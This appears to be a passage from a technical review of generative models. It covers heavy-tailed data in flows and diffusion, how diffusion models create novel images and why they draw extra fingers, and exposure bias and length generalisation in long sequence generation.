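Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extended the argument to diffusion models. They treat all the sampling steps as one function, whose slope limit is the product of the limits for the individual steps, and this makes the bound much weaker. If each of 1,000 steps could stretch distances by just 1%, L would be about 21,000, and the inequality would rule out almost no values of practical interest. The theorem shows that the far tail must eventually be too thin, but experiments are needed to find out whether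 a diffusion model falls short at sizes that matter.

### How far the models fell short

Jaini and colleagues tested Real-NVP, a normalizing flow (a generator that turns noise into data through a series of reversible steps). They measured how heavy a distribution's tail is with a coefficient γ. Far out in the tail, an event ten times rarer is about 10^γ times larger. The target data had a coefficient of 0.81, so events ten times rarer were about 6.5 times larger. The noise had a coefficient of 0.15, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4. The trained model's output had the same coefficient as the noise, so training had not changed how heavy the tail was.

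Tam and Dunson trained several generative adversarial networks and a diffusion model on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The generated points matched the centre of the data well, but none of the models reproduced the distant outliers. A variational autoencoder failed to train on these data. Tam and Dunson also trained a generative adversarial network on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices, the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones, from 2008 to 2024. Its output reproduced the tendency of the two indices to move together but contained too few large gains and losses. The paper presents these comparisons as graphs and does not give a number for the size of the shortfall.

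### Heavier noise and logarithmic scales

*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes two ways around the theorem. Designers can start from noise with tails as heavy as the data's, or use a function whose slope is unbounded.

In *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual Gaussian noise with noise from a Student-t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its parameter ν gets smaller. To produce this noise, the program draws Gaussian noise for the whole image, then multiplies all of it by one random factor. With ν = 3, this factor is greater than 3 in about 5% of draws. Without the factor, the noise for an image of 128 by 128 pixels has almost the same overall size in every draw. Pandey and colleagues suspect that this uniformity is why ordinary diffusion models neglect the tails.

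They trained their models on American weather data from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on data from 2021. The models predicted the liquid water in a column of air and the vertical wind speed for the next hour. They compared the tails of the predictions and the real data using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Quantity | Noise | Distance between tails | Root-mean-square error |
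|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | Gaussian | 0.715 | 4.473 |
| Liquid water | Student-t, ν = 5 | 0.665 | 4.361 |
| Liquid water | Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.419 | 4.526 |
| Vertical wind | Gaussian | 0.345 | 0.664 |
| Vertical wind | Student-t, ν = 5 | 0.323 | 0.674 |
| Vertical wind | Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.111 | 0.734 |

The heaviest noise gave by far the most realistic tails but also the largest average errors, with the error for wind rising by about 11%. This may be partly because root-mean-square error tends to be lower for cautious predictions. A model that predicts a strong gust slightly in the wrong place is wrong both where it predicted the gust and where the gust occurred, while a model that predicts moderate wind everywhere has a smaller total error. The best choice of ν therefore depends on whether users care more about average accuracy or about extremes.

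The setting also has to suit the data, which is difficult when a model covers many quantities. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) used 100,000 samples of weather data to test a method that learns the shape of the noise. For precipitation, the distance between the generated and real tails was 0.207 with Gaussian noise, 0.101 with Student-t noise and 0.039 with learned noise. The error in how often extreme events occurred fell much less, from 0.97 with Gaussian noise to 0.89 with Student-t noise and 0.76 with learned noise. Neither Student-t nor learned noise can make up for training data that lack strong storms.

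*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) leaves the noise Gaussian and changes the scale of the data instead. The method replaces each value x with sign(x) · log(1 + |x|) before training and reverses this after sampling. A value of 1,000 becomes about 6.9, so the network only has to learn a light-tailed distribution. The reverse step is an exponential function, whose slope has no limit, so the theorem no longer applies. But this step also magnifies errors. If the network produces 7.0 instead of 6.9, the final value is about 10% too large.

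Pachebat tested the method on artificial data with up to 100 variables. With the heaviest tails and 100 variables, its median error on the heavy-tailed variables was 0.53, compared with 0.92 for the best of three earlier methods. With 10 variables, its error was almost the same as the best earlier method's, at 0.52 compared with 0.53. Pachebat claims "zero severe divergences" in the abstract, but this depends on the threshold. In the hardest setting, 14% of the runs had an error above 1, which Pachebat elsewhere calls a catastrophic failure. For the earlier methods, the rate was as high as 59%. The main benchmark included only methods designed for heavy tails, so it does not show how much the logarithm improves on an ordinary Gaussian model.

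### What networks do with inputs outside the training range

Overshooting pixels and extreme noise both give a network inputs that it rarely or never received in training. Its response depends partly on its activation function, the non-linear function applied between layers. The common ReLU function returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network therefore computes a function made of a finite number of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces continue forever.

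*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. The proof assumes training with squared error and a very wide network whose weights barely change. Suppose such a network has learned y = x² between −1 and 1 and continues with the slope it had at the edge, which is 2. At x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of the correct 9. The network can extrapolate well if the true relation is a straight line and the training data are diverse enough. This may be another advantage of a logarithmic scale, because Pachebat shows that on that scale the score function is nearly constant, instead of curved, in the tail of a common heavy-tailed distribution.

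Networks with smooth activation functions are harder to predict. GELU, for example, rises in almost a straight line for large positive inputs and approaches 0 for large negative ones, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network that diverged on both sides. A likely reason is that some units have negative input weights, so they grow as the input becomes more negative.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found instead that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing any input. For a network that minimizes squared error, this guess is the average of the correct answers in the training data.

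These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero, and because inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. The ReLU theorem covers inputs that keep growing in one direction, such as a wind speed far above any in the data. A photograph of an unfamiliar object still has pixel values from 0 to 255, so it never gets far from the training data in that sense. Linear continuation is therefore the better guess for a ReLU network when the input values go far beyond the training range. Reversion to a constant is a better guess when the content is unfamiliar but the values are ordinary, although this is a tendency that no theorem guarantees.

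A diffusion model's output can leave the valid range even when its network reverts to a constant. In the earlier example of a noisy pixel, the program multiplied the clean value by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. Suppose that overshoot in an earlier step has produced a noisy value of 3.0. The clean value can be at most 1, so the noise must be at least about 3.7. If the network instead predicts the average noise, which is 0, the program calculates a clean value of 3.0 / 0.8 = 3.75 and has to clip it. A network that predicts the clean pixel directly would revert to the average brightness of the training images, which is within the range.

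## How diffusion models make images that are not in their data

An image can have valid pixel values and still show something that no training image contains, such as trousers with three legs. Most new images are less odd, and users want new images. But a diffusion network that reached the lowest possible loss on a finite set of images could only reproduce those images.

### Why a perfect fit would only copy

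Suppose the training set contains N images, φ₁ to φ_N. During training, every noisy image x at step t is one of these images, scaled by √ᾱₜ, plus noise. Because the noise comes from a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from image i:

Wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − √ᾱₜ φᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √ᾱₜ φⱼ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

This is a softmax in which a training image's logit falls with its squared distance from x. The estimate of the clean image with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all training images, weighted by these probabilities. The corresponding score, which Kamb and Ganguli call the ideal score, is

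s(x) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(x) · (√ᾱₜ φᵢ − x) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

Each term pulls x towards one training image. When the noise is heavy, the weights are similar, so the average is a blur. As the noise decreases, the weights become more unequal. The table shows this for a noisy value of 0.2 and a training set of two one-pixel images with values −1 and 1.

| ᾱₜ | Weight of the image with value 1 | Best estimate of the clean value |
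|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 59% | 0.19 |
| 0.64 | 71% | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

In actual sampling, the weights separate even faster because the noisy value also moves. The pull towards 1 brings it closer, which gives that image more weight and strengthens the pull. In an image with thousands of pixels, the squared distances add up across pixels, so a single training image can have nearly all the weight while much of the noise remains.

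Sampling with the ideal score exactly reverses the addition of noise, so the outputs have the same distribution as the training set, and each one is a copy of one of the N training images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) mentions one exception, a training set whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, which would be far larger than any real collection.

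Every new image therefore results from an error in the learned function. Arbitrary errors would mostly produce static or smears, so we need to explain why the model's errors so often produce plausible pictures.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole image. These networks' estimate for each pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). The ideal score is not local, because each training image's weight depends on every pixel.

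They then derived the function with the smallest squared error that a network with these restrictions could compute. With locality alone, the formula for the weights keeps its form, but the distances cover only the patch Ω around the pixel p:

Wᵢ(x, p) ∝ exp(−‖x_Ω − √ᾱₜ φᵢ,Ω‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

The feedback that would make a whole image converge on one training image now operates separately in each neighbourhood, so the top left can converge on one training image and the bottom right on another. If the function is also equivariant, a patch can converge on a training patch from any position, so a texture from the corner of one photograph can appear in the middle of the output. Equivariance without locality adds very little, because the model could then produce only shifted copies of whole training images.

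Kamb and Ganguli proved that each pixel in the finished pictures has exactly the same value as the central pixel of the training patch most similar to the generated pixel's surroundings. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic.

The simplest example uses two training images, one all black and one all white, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels and edges that wrap around. Every training patch is then entirely black or white, so the theorem requires only that each pixel have the majority colour of the nine pixels in its patch. A black stripe two pixels wide on a white background meets this condition because each of its pixels has six black pixels in its patch, but a stripe one pixel wide fails because each has only three. About 4.9 million images of 32 by 32 pixels made only of vertical stripes meet the condition, whereas a model using the ideal score could produce only the two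 training images.

### How closely trained networks match the theory

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the finished images. The formula needs one measurement from the network, the size of the neighbourhood at each step. The neighbourhood starts large and shrinks to less than about 5 pixels late in sampling.

The tests compared the formula's predictions with small images made by two kinds of convolutional network. A ResNet keeps the image at full size throughout, while a U-Net shrinks it in stages and then enlarges it. The table gives the median r², which is 1 when the prediction is perfect.

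| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

These figures come from the results section. The abstract gives 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each collection, which is higher than the results section's figures for the clothing and the photographs. On faces, the version of the formula with locality but no equivariance matched the U-Net best. Eyes and mouths appear at similar positions in all the face images, and the U-Net's neighbourhood can cover the whole picture, so the network can determine a pixel's position. The ResNet's neighbourhood covers at most 17 by 17 pixels of the 32 by 32 image.

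Most larger image generators also contain attention layers, which compare distant parts of the image directly. For a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR10, the formula's median r² over 100 images fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score. Many of the network's pictures looked like a coherent object cut out of the formula's mosaic.

Attention layers may rely on distant regions of the image less than their design allows. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still produced coherent images after every attention layer was replaced with a version limited to a window of 13 by 13 positions. In layers where the network has shrunk the image, this window can still cover much of it, so the result does not show that the whole system uses only nearby regions.

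A high r² is also weaker evidence for mosaics than it seems. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) included the Wiener filter in a comparison. This classic linear method for removing noise uses only the average image and the correlations between pixels, yet it matched the trained network better than every recent formula based on a modified ideal score. A Wiener filter does not assemble patches, so much of the agreement must come from broad patterns of light and dark that very different formulas get right. Lukoianov and colleagues got the best match by putting sensitivity patterns calculated from the data into Kamb and Ganguli's formula.

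Lukoianov and colleagues also disagree with Kamb and Ganguli about where locality comes from, attributing it to the training images. Nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so even the best linear denoiser relies mostly on a pixel's neighbours, although it has access to the whole image. When they changed the pixel statistics of a training set too slightly for people to notice, they could make the trained network depend on distant pixels in whatever pattern they chose.

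### Small changes in architecture, large changes in output

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither locality nor the statistics of the data can explain the results. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 face images, then generated images with each from the same starting noise.

| Version of the U-Net | Generated images |
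|---|---|
| Standard, with three shrinking stages | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four shrinking stages | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two shrinking stages | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (less capacity in each layer) | Blurred faces |
| Edges that wrap around | Images that ignore position in the frame |

All five versions learned from the same data, so the data alone cannot explain the differences between them. Neighbourhood size cannot explain all the differences either, because the versions with fewer channels and with wrapped edges have the same neighbourhood size as the standard one.

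Each extra shrinking stage enlarges the neighbourhood, and the largest neighbourhood led to copying, which agrees with the locality theory. Kamb and Ganguli had already described the effect of wrapped edges and included the treatment of edges in their formula. The blurred faces are harder for them to explain. Levine and Weiss support the comparison with sample pictures but do not count the copies.

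Their experiment with fully connected networks, which have no locality, is a stronger objection. A network with 1,000 units in its hidden layer, equal to the number of training images, copied those images. Networks with 500 or 100 units produced new, less detailed images. So a network can also produce new images because it has too little capacity to store the training images.

Levine and Weiss can calculate the distribution of outputs for some simple denoisers. A linear denoiser always generates a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training images, whatever else those images contain. If a denoiser passes everything through a layer of h numbers, its outputs lie on a surface with h dimensions. Different restrictions therefore produce different kinds of novelty, though these results don't predict what a full-sized U-Net will generate.

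### Why new images come before copies

The calculations so far assume that the network has reached the best function its design allows. Training usually stops well before that, and Bonnaire and colleagues showed that when it stops matters a great deal. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey face images and checked the outputs during training. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

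With 4 million parameters, the network needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good faces, however many images it learned from. It began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image in the training set. That is about 300,000 steps with 1,000 images, and would be nearly 10 million with 32,768. Between 100,000 steps and the start of copying, the network produces good images that are new. With fewer than about 330 training images, there would be no such period, because copying would start before 100,000 steps.

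Repetition alone does not seem to explain when copying starts. With batches of up to 512 images per step, copying started after the program had used each image about 150,000 times, for most set sizes. But larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size when every step used the whole training set, which meant that at any given step each image had been used equally often regardless of set size.

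Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal score. Its broad outline depends little on which images are in the training set, but at low noise it has many sharp changes between one training image and the next. Neural networks learn slowly varying functions first, so they pick up the shared outline early and the sharp changes much later. A larger training set makes the sharp changes harder to fit. The researchers derived the same pattern mathematically for a simplified network.

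Wider networks reached both stages sooner, in proportion to their width. Comparing architectures after the same amount of training, as Levine and Weiss did, may therefore partly measure how soon each one starts to copy. If the training set is large enough for the network's capacity, copying never starts, however long training continues. According to a talk abstract, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, the patch theory also predicts the outputs of more powerful diffusion models early in training.

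The amount of data also determines how good the new images are. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) studied this with sets of 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. For each set size and each of four network sizes, they trained four models on separately drawn images and estimated how much information a generated image contains about which model produced it. This amount is high when the models copy, because an output then identifies its training set, and close to zero when they have all learned the same distribution.

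The change from copying to generalising was gradual, spanning more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes. Pai and colleagues explain this by assuming that models stop memorising different parts of the data at different sizes. A model can also stop copying well before it makes good pictures. Just past the change, the largest network produced new but blurred images, which became more realistic as the training set grew further.

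### Values in the gaps between clusters

A smooth function can also lead to outputs that should not exist. In 2024, Aithal and colleagues showed this on a problem simple enough that they knew the correct answer. They drew 50,000 numbers from three narrow normal distributions, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, then trained a diffusion model on these numbers and generated 100 million samples.

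Some generated samples lay between the clusters. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from both 1 and 2, and a sample from the true distribution would fall that far from its cluster's center roughly once in 10²³ draws. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the true one, which they could calculate for this distribution, no samples appeared in the gaps. The errors therefore came from the learned score, not from the sampling procedure alone.

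In the example with two one-pixel images, the best estimate of the clean value switches from −1 to 1 as the noisy value rises past 0. The slope at 0 is √ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ), which is about 2 at ᾱₜ = 0.64, about 100 at 0.99 and about 10,000 at 0.9999. If a network's slope cannot exceed 10, its estimate rises from −1 to 1 as the noisy value goes from −0.1 to 0.1. For a noisy value of 0.05, it estimates 0.5 instead of 1, and sampling can then end between the two images.

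Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation and found that its rate depended mainly on three factors:

- **Training data:** more examples reduced the share of samples in the gaps.
- **Separation of the clusters:** when they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and its neighbour. The width of each cluster matters too.
- **Sampling steps:** more steps meant fewer samples in the gaps. A likely reason is that a value near the middle of a gap then has more chances to move out of it.

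They also arranged 25 clusters in a square grid. The stray samples lay between clusters that were nearest neighbours. When they turned the grid to form a diamond, no stray samples appeared between clusters on the same horizontal line, because those clusters were no longer nearest neighbours.

Mode interpolation combines two valid values x and y into a value between them, θx + (1 − θ)y, with θ between 0 and 1. It therefore cannot produce values outside the range of the training data. It can explain an output of 1.5 in the three-cluster test but not an output of 5, and it cannot explain a pixel brighter than any in the training set.

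### Doubled shapes and extra fingers

Images are harder to analyse because their clusters are not points on a line. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on black-and-white pictures with three columns. The left column could contain a triangle, the middle one a square and the right one a pentagon, each with a probability of 50%. No training picture had two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

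Averaging two such pictures pixel by pixel would give two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore propose that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They plotted the values from the U-Net's narrowest layer on a two-dimensional map. Pictures with a square at both the top and the bottom lay between pictures with only a top square and pictures with only a bottom one. They regard this as confirmation, but they made the map with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so the position of a group between two others is weak evidence. In the test with numbers, they could replace the learned score with the true one, but here they had no true score to use.

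As a realistic test, Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, taken from a collection with 190 subjects. The model drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The hands in the photographs were large and fully visible, so these faults can occur even without small or partly hidden hands in the training data, which is a common explanation for them. They offer mode interpolation as a hypothesis for why large image generators draw extra fingers.

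### Detecting and reducing the faults

Aithal and colleagues noticed that the model's estimate of the clean image kept changing late in sampling when a sample was going to end in a gap. For valid samples, the estimate soon settled. They turned this into a score:

Hal(x) = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) · Σₜ (x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ − m)²

where x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ is the estimate of the clean image at step t, m is the average of these estimates, and the sum runs over the steps from T₁ to T₂. A high value suggests a fault.

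| Data | Faulty samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| 25 clusters in a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The researchers labelled 88 generated images of hands as having five fingers and 40 as having too many or too few. At the rates in the table, the filter would reduce the share of faulty hands from 31% to about 10%, but it would discard about 38% of all the images.

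Instead of discarding faulty images afterwards, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, tried to prevent them during sampling. A separate network, the classifier, estimates which class the noisy image most probably belongs to. The program then adjusts the score to make that class more probable:

ŝ(x) = s(x) + λ · ∇ log p(c* | x)

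Here c* is the most probable class at the current step, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Dynamic guidance recomputes c* at every step. Ordinary classifier guidance uses a class fixed before sampling starts, so it may have to push the image a long way from where the starting noise would have led.

The choice of classes determines which mixtures dynamic guidance suppresses. Some mixtures are valid, such as a skin tone between two others, but mixing two finger positions may produce an extra finger. Triaridis and colleagues therefore want to sharpen the score only between classes whose mixtures are faulty. In a test on images that should each contain only one kind of shape, the method sharpened the score between different shapes but not between different positions of the same shape.

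Researchers compared how much the number of faulty images fell on each of three collections. Aithal and colleagues also used two of these, the mixed shapes and the hands.

| Method | One kind of shape | Mixed shapes | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Guidance towards a fixed class | 11% | −2% | 18% |
| Dynamic guidance | 74% | 73% | 45% |

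On hands, the variance score did no better than chance, since discarding a random 10% of images would also remove about 10% of the faulty ones. Aithal and colleagues reported a much better result. Triaridis and colleagues used only 25 sampling steps, which may give too few estimates for the variance to be informative. They also discarded only 10% of images, far fewer than had to be discarded in the original test to remove 80% of the faulty hands.

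For text prompts, Triaridis and colleagues used language models to write more specific versions of a prompt, such as a horse lying down or galloping, and to choose the closest one during sampling. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image generator, this reduced the share of images that 18 participants judged faulty from 52.7% to 45.3%, a much smaller improvement than on the shapes. Dynamic guidance can also make outputs less varied. On ImageNet, the share of generated images that resembled real ones rose from 53% to 77%, but the share of real images within the range of the generated ones fell from 61% to 52%.

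### Two explanations of extra fingers

Kamb and Ganguli attribute wrong numbers of limbs to the small neighbourhoods used late in sampling. Two places where a finger could form may be too far apart to share a neighbourhood, so the calculation at one place doesn't depend on the other or on the total number of fingers. Their networks generated trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same faults from the same starting noise, which is more specific evidence for their explanation than a high r² over whole images.

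Aithal and colleagues would explain a six-fingered hand as a sample from a gap between valid hands in the network's representation. Their test with numbers on a line shows that smoothing can cause faults without locality, because a single number has no neighbourhoods. Kamb and Ganguli's formula shows that locality can cause faults without smoothing by a network, because it uses exact weights for the patches. Either mechanism can therefore cause faults, but how much each contributes in a given image generator is an open question.

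The results so far do not settle which explanation is right. A local model would also draw two squares if they were far enough apart, so the doubled shapes fit both explanations. The network that drew the extra fingers belongs to a family with attention layers, so it could combine information from distant parts of the hand, which counts against a small neighbourhood as the only cause. Dynamic guidance also fits both explanations. Its classifier evaluates the whole image, so it both sharpens the score and brings in information from outside the neighbourhood.

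Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, come closest to isolating the effect of distance. They made 2,048 tiny images, each with four blocks, and filled every block with a pair of colours. The pairings varied between images but stayed the same within each one, so if red went with green in one block, it had to go with green in every other block. A small convolutional network that could not compare the blocks followed this rule in 10.9% of its images, compared with 5.4% for random pairs. With one added attention layer, the figure rose to 64.0%. Information from distant regions helped, but more than a third of the images still broke the rule. The extra layer also added parameters, so some of the gain could come from greater capacity.

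A more decisive experiment would separately vary how much of the image the network can use at once and how smooth its score is, on images with a fixed number of identical parts. Researchers could train networks of equal capacity with attention windows of different sizes, and repeat the test with the parts closer together or further apart. If locality is the main cause, errors should become common once the distance between the parts exceeds the window, and more sampling steps should not remove them. If smoothing is the main cause, a network whose window covers the whole image should still make errors, but they should become rarer with more sampling steps or more training images. For the shapes, researchers could also calculate Kamb and Ganguli's formula, starting from the same noise as a trained network. If the network produced doubled shapes that the formula did not, something other than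 locality would have to explain them.

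## How structure drifts in long outputs

A long piece of generated music can lose its form for at least two reasons. A model that writes one token after another continues from its own output instead of the real music it was trained on, and the piece can grow longer than any training sequence.

### Exposure bias

During training, a next-token model always predicts from a real prefix, such as the first bars of a tune that a person wrote, but during generation it predicts from its own earlier tokens. Suppose it is writing a tune in D major and samples an F natural where an F sharp belongs. Hardly any training tune contains this prefix, so the model has had little training in continuing it. The F natural also makes the prefix slightly more like a tune in D minor, which makes another F natural more likely. After two or three, the model may carry on in D minor.

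Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training and use. The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a car in a racing game by copying a human player. A good driver rarely leaves the track, so the examples contain little about how to get back onto it, and a small steering error can lead to a larger one.

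The classic result in this field is that the total error can grow with the square of the length. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step as long as the prefix is familiar, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the program never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1 errors, and the expected total is at most

Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

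The table shows the expected number of errors when ε is 1 in 10,000.

| Steps | If an error has no effect on later steps | If the program never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 7.9 |

Doubling the length doubles the errors in the middle column and roughly quadruples them in the last one.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the program acts, an expert says what to do in the situations it gets into, and the program is trained again with those answers added to the training data. According to *MPC-Inspired Neural Network Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), the error then grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. The method is hard to apply to music because no expert is available to give the right continuation of thousands of slightly wrong tunes.

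### Training a video model on its own output

Many recent video generators produce a few frames at a time, continuing from the frames already made. Within seconds, the picture often becomes oversaturated and loses its texture. Wang, Shin and colleagues reduced this drift in *Clean Forcing* (2026) by training a correction on the model's own output.

One experiment isolated the effect of earlier drifted frames by adding noise to a chunk of a drifted video and having the model denoise it twice, once after drifted frames and once after clean ones. About 95% of the difference between the two predictions stayed the same when the random noise changed. The drift therefore pushes the picture in a consistent direction, which a network can learn to counteract. *LongForcing* (2026) also found a direction of drift common to 20 different videos.

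Wang and colleagues then trained a small add-on, 0.4% of the model's size, to predict from a drifted history what the unchanged model would predict from a clean one. The unchanged model therefore serves as the expert. It can also supply the clean histories, because it does not drift when it generates a five-second clip all at once. In a second stage, they generated new videos with the correction switched on and added them to the training data, as in DAgger. They also penalised any error that a corrected chunk caused in the next one.

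To measure drift, they scored the image quality of the frames and subtracted the average for the whole video from the average for its first fifth. Over 50 seconds and 128 prompts, the original model drifted by 11.27 points. The first stage alone reduced this to 4.77, and the second stage to 1.65. When the training data also included 40 real clips, the drift was −0.16, so quality did not measurably decline. Viewers comparing the last ten seconds preferred this version to the original in 93% of their judgments.

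Four settings of training-free methods all made the drift worse, scoring between 12.05 and 20.55. One of them adds random noise to the earlier frames, which poorly matches a mostly systematic error. Self Forcing, an earlier method that trains the whole model on its own output, scored 1.08 on the same prompts, so the benefit does not depend on the small add-on.

These scores measure each frame separately. Wang and colleagues checked that the videos still contained movement, but a video with sharp frames and no sensible order of events could get a good drift score. The remedy may also work only up to a certain length, since *Rolling Sink* (2026) reports that models with this kind of training drift again when they run far past the length they were trained on.

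### How serious exposure bias is in practice

Language models regularly write long, coherent texts, so the worst case is clearly too pessimistic for them, but researchers have disagreed for years about how far off it is. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) recounts that Schmidt questioned in 2019 whether the effect was large in open-ended text, while Wang and Sennrich linked it in 2020 to made-up content in machine translation.

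The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a popular argument for severe decay. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, a sequence of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of containing no errors. With e = 0.001 and 2,000 tokens, this is about 14%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula assumes errors are independent. A transformer can attend to the correct tokens from before an error, and there is evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on. The formula also counts a sequence with a single error as a failure, which is too strict for a tune, though reasonable for a proof.

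A model can probably recover from its own errors more easily when its training data contain sequences with errors in them. Text from the internet is full of mistakes followed by sensible sentences, so a language model has examples of how to continue after an error. A small collection of carefully edited folk tunes contains far fewer such examples.

The effect also depends on the kind of token. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) describes a model that cleans up noisy speech. Its output was considerably worse on every measure when it continued from its own tokens than from the correct ones. The drop was larger for a type of token that requires several predictions at each moment. If a model predicts eight tokens at once, each with a 1% chance of error, at least one is wrong about 8% of the time. A second pass that refined the output restored much of the lost quality.

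To separate exposure bias from ordinary prediction errors, *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure that compares a small model with the larger one it learned from:

excess error = (R(l) − l·ε(l)) / (l·ε(l)) × 100%

Here R(l) is the small model's total error over l tokens when it continues from its own prefixes, and ε(l) is its average error per token when it continues from the larger model's prefixes. If ε(l) is 0.02, a text of 500 tokens should have a total error of 10. If the actual total is 13, the excess is 30%. This percentage would keep rising with length if errors grew with the square of the length, but would level off if they grew in proportion to it.

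*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applied the same measure to small models that process both images and text and still found an excess. Exposure bias therefore exists in current models, but the evidence does not support a general law of quadratic growth. The measure also treats the larger model's predictions as correct, so it cannot detect drift that both models share.

### Positions outside the training range

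A model can fail even with a perfect prefix if the prefix is longer than any in training. Attention layers compare tokens by their content, so designers usually add information about each token's position. Training covers only a limited range of positions. If the model learns a separate set of numbers for each position up to 2,048, it has none for position 2,049. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that such encodings are undefined beyond the training length.

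Many language models use rotary encoding, which has a value for every position. It splits the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the network compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on the distance between them. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, give the usual angle per step for pair m as

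ωₘ = 10,000^(−2(m−1)/d)

where d is the number of values in each comparison. The first pair turns by one radian per token, so it goes through every angle many times during training. With d = 128, the last pair turns so slowly that it covers only about 27° over 4,096 tokens. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens it reaches 54°, and the network has no experience of the angles in between. The largest distances leave the observed range first. In music, these are the distances a model has to bridge to bring back an opening theme at the end.

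A common fix is to slow the rotation to fit a longer sequence into the old range of angles. Gelberg and colleagues found that, without further training, one such method (YaRN) worked about as well as cutting off the start of the text. The model still predicted the next word well, but it could not retrieve facts from far back. They explain that the slow pairs mostly match tokens by content, and rescaling disturbs this matching. Their method removes the position encoding after training, then briefly retrains the model at the original length.

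In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) keep positions within a fixed range from the start. They give tokens random positions between 0 and 1, in ascending order, during training, then spread any number of tokens evenly over the same interval when the model is used. On a text-copying task, their model was right about 80% of the time at twice the training length, while a model without position encoding was right only about 20% of the time at 1.5 times the training length. They tested only small models, and accuracy still fell as the texts got longer.

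### Current results on longer sequences

Length generalisation is the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) show that it depends on the training procedure as well as on position encoding. They started from a version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, that had been trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. They limited most of its attention layers to the latest 4,000 tokens and trained it further on sequences of the same length, with or without dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero during training.

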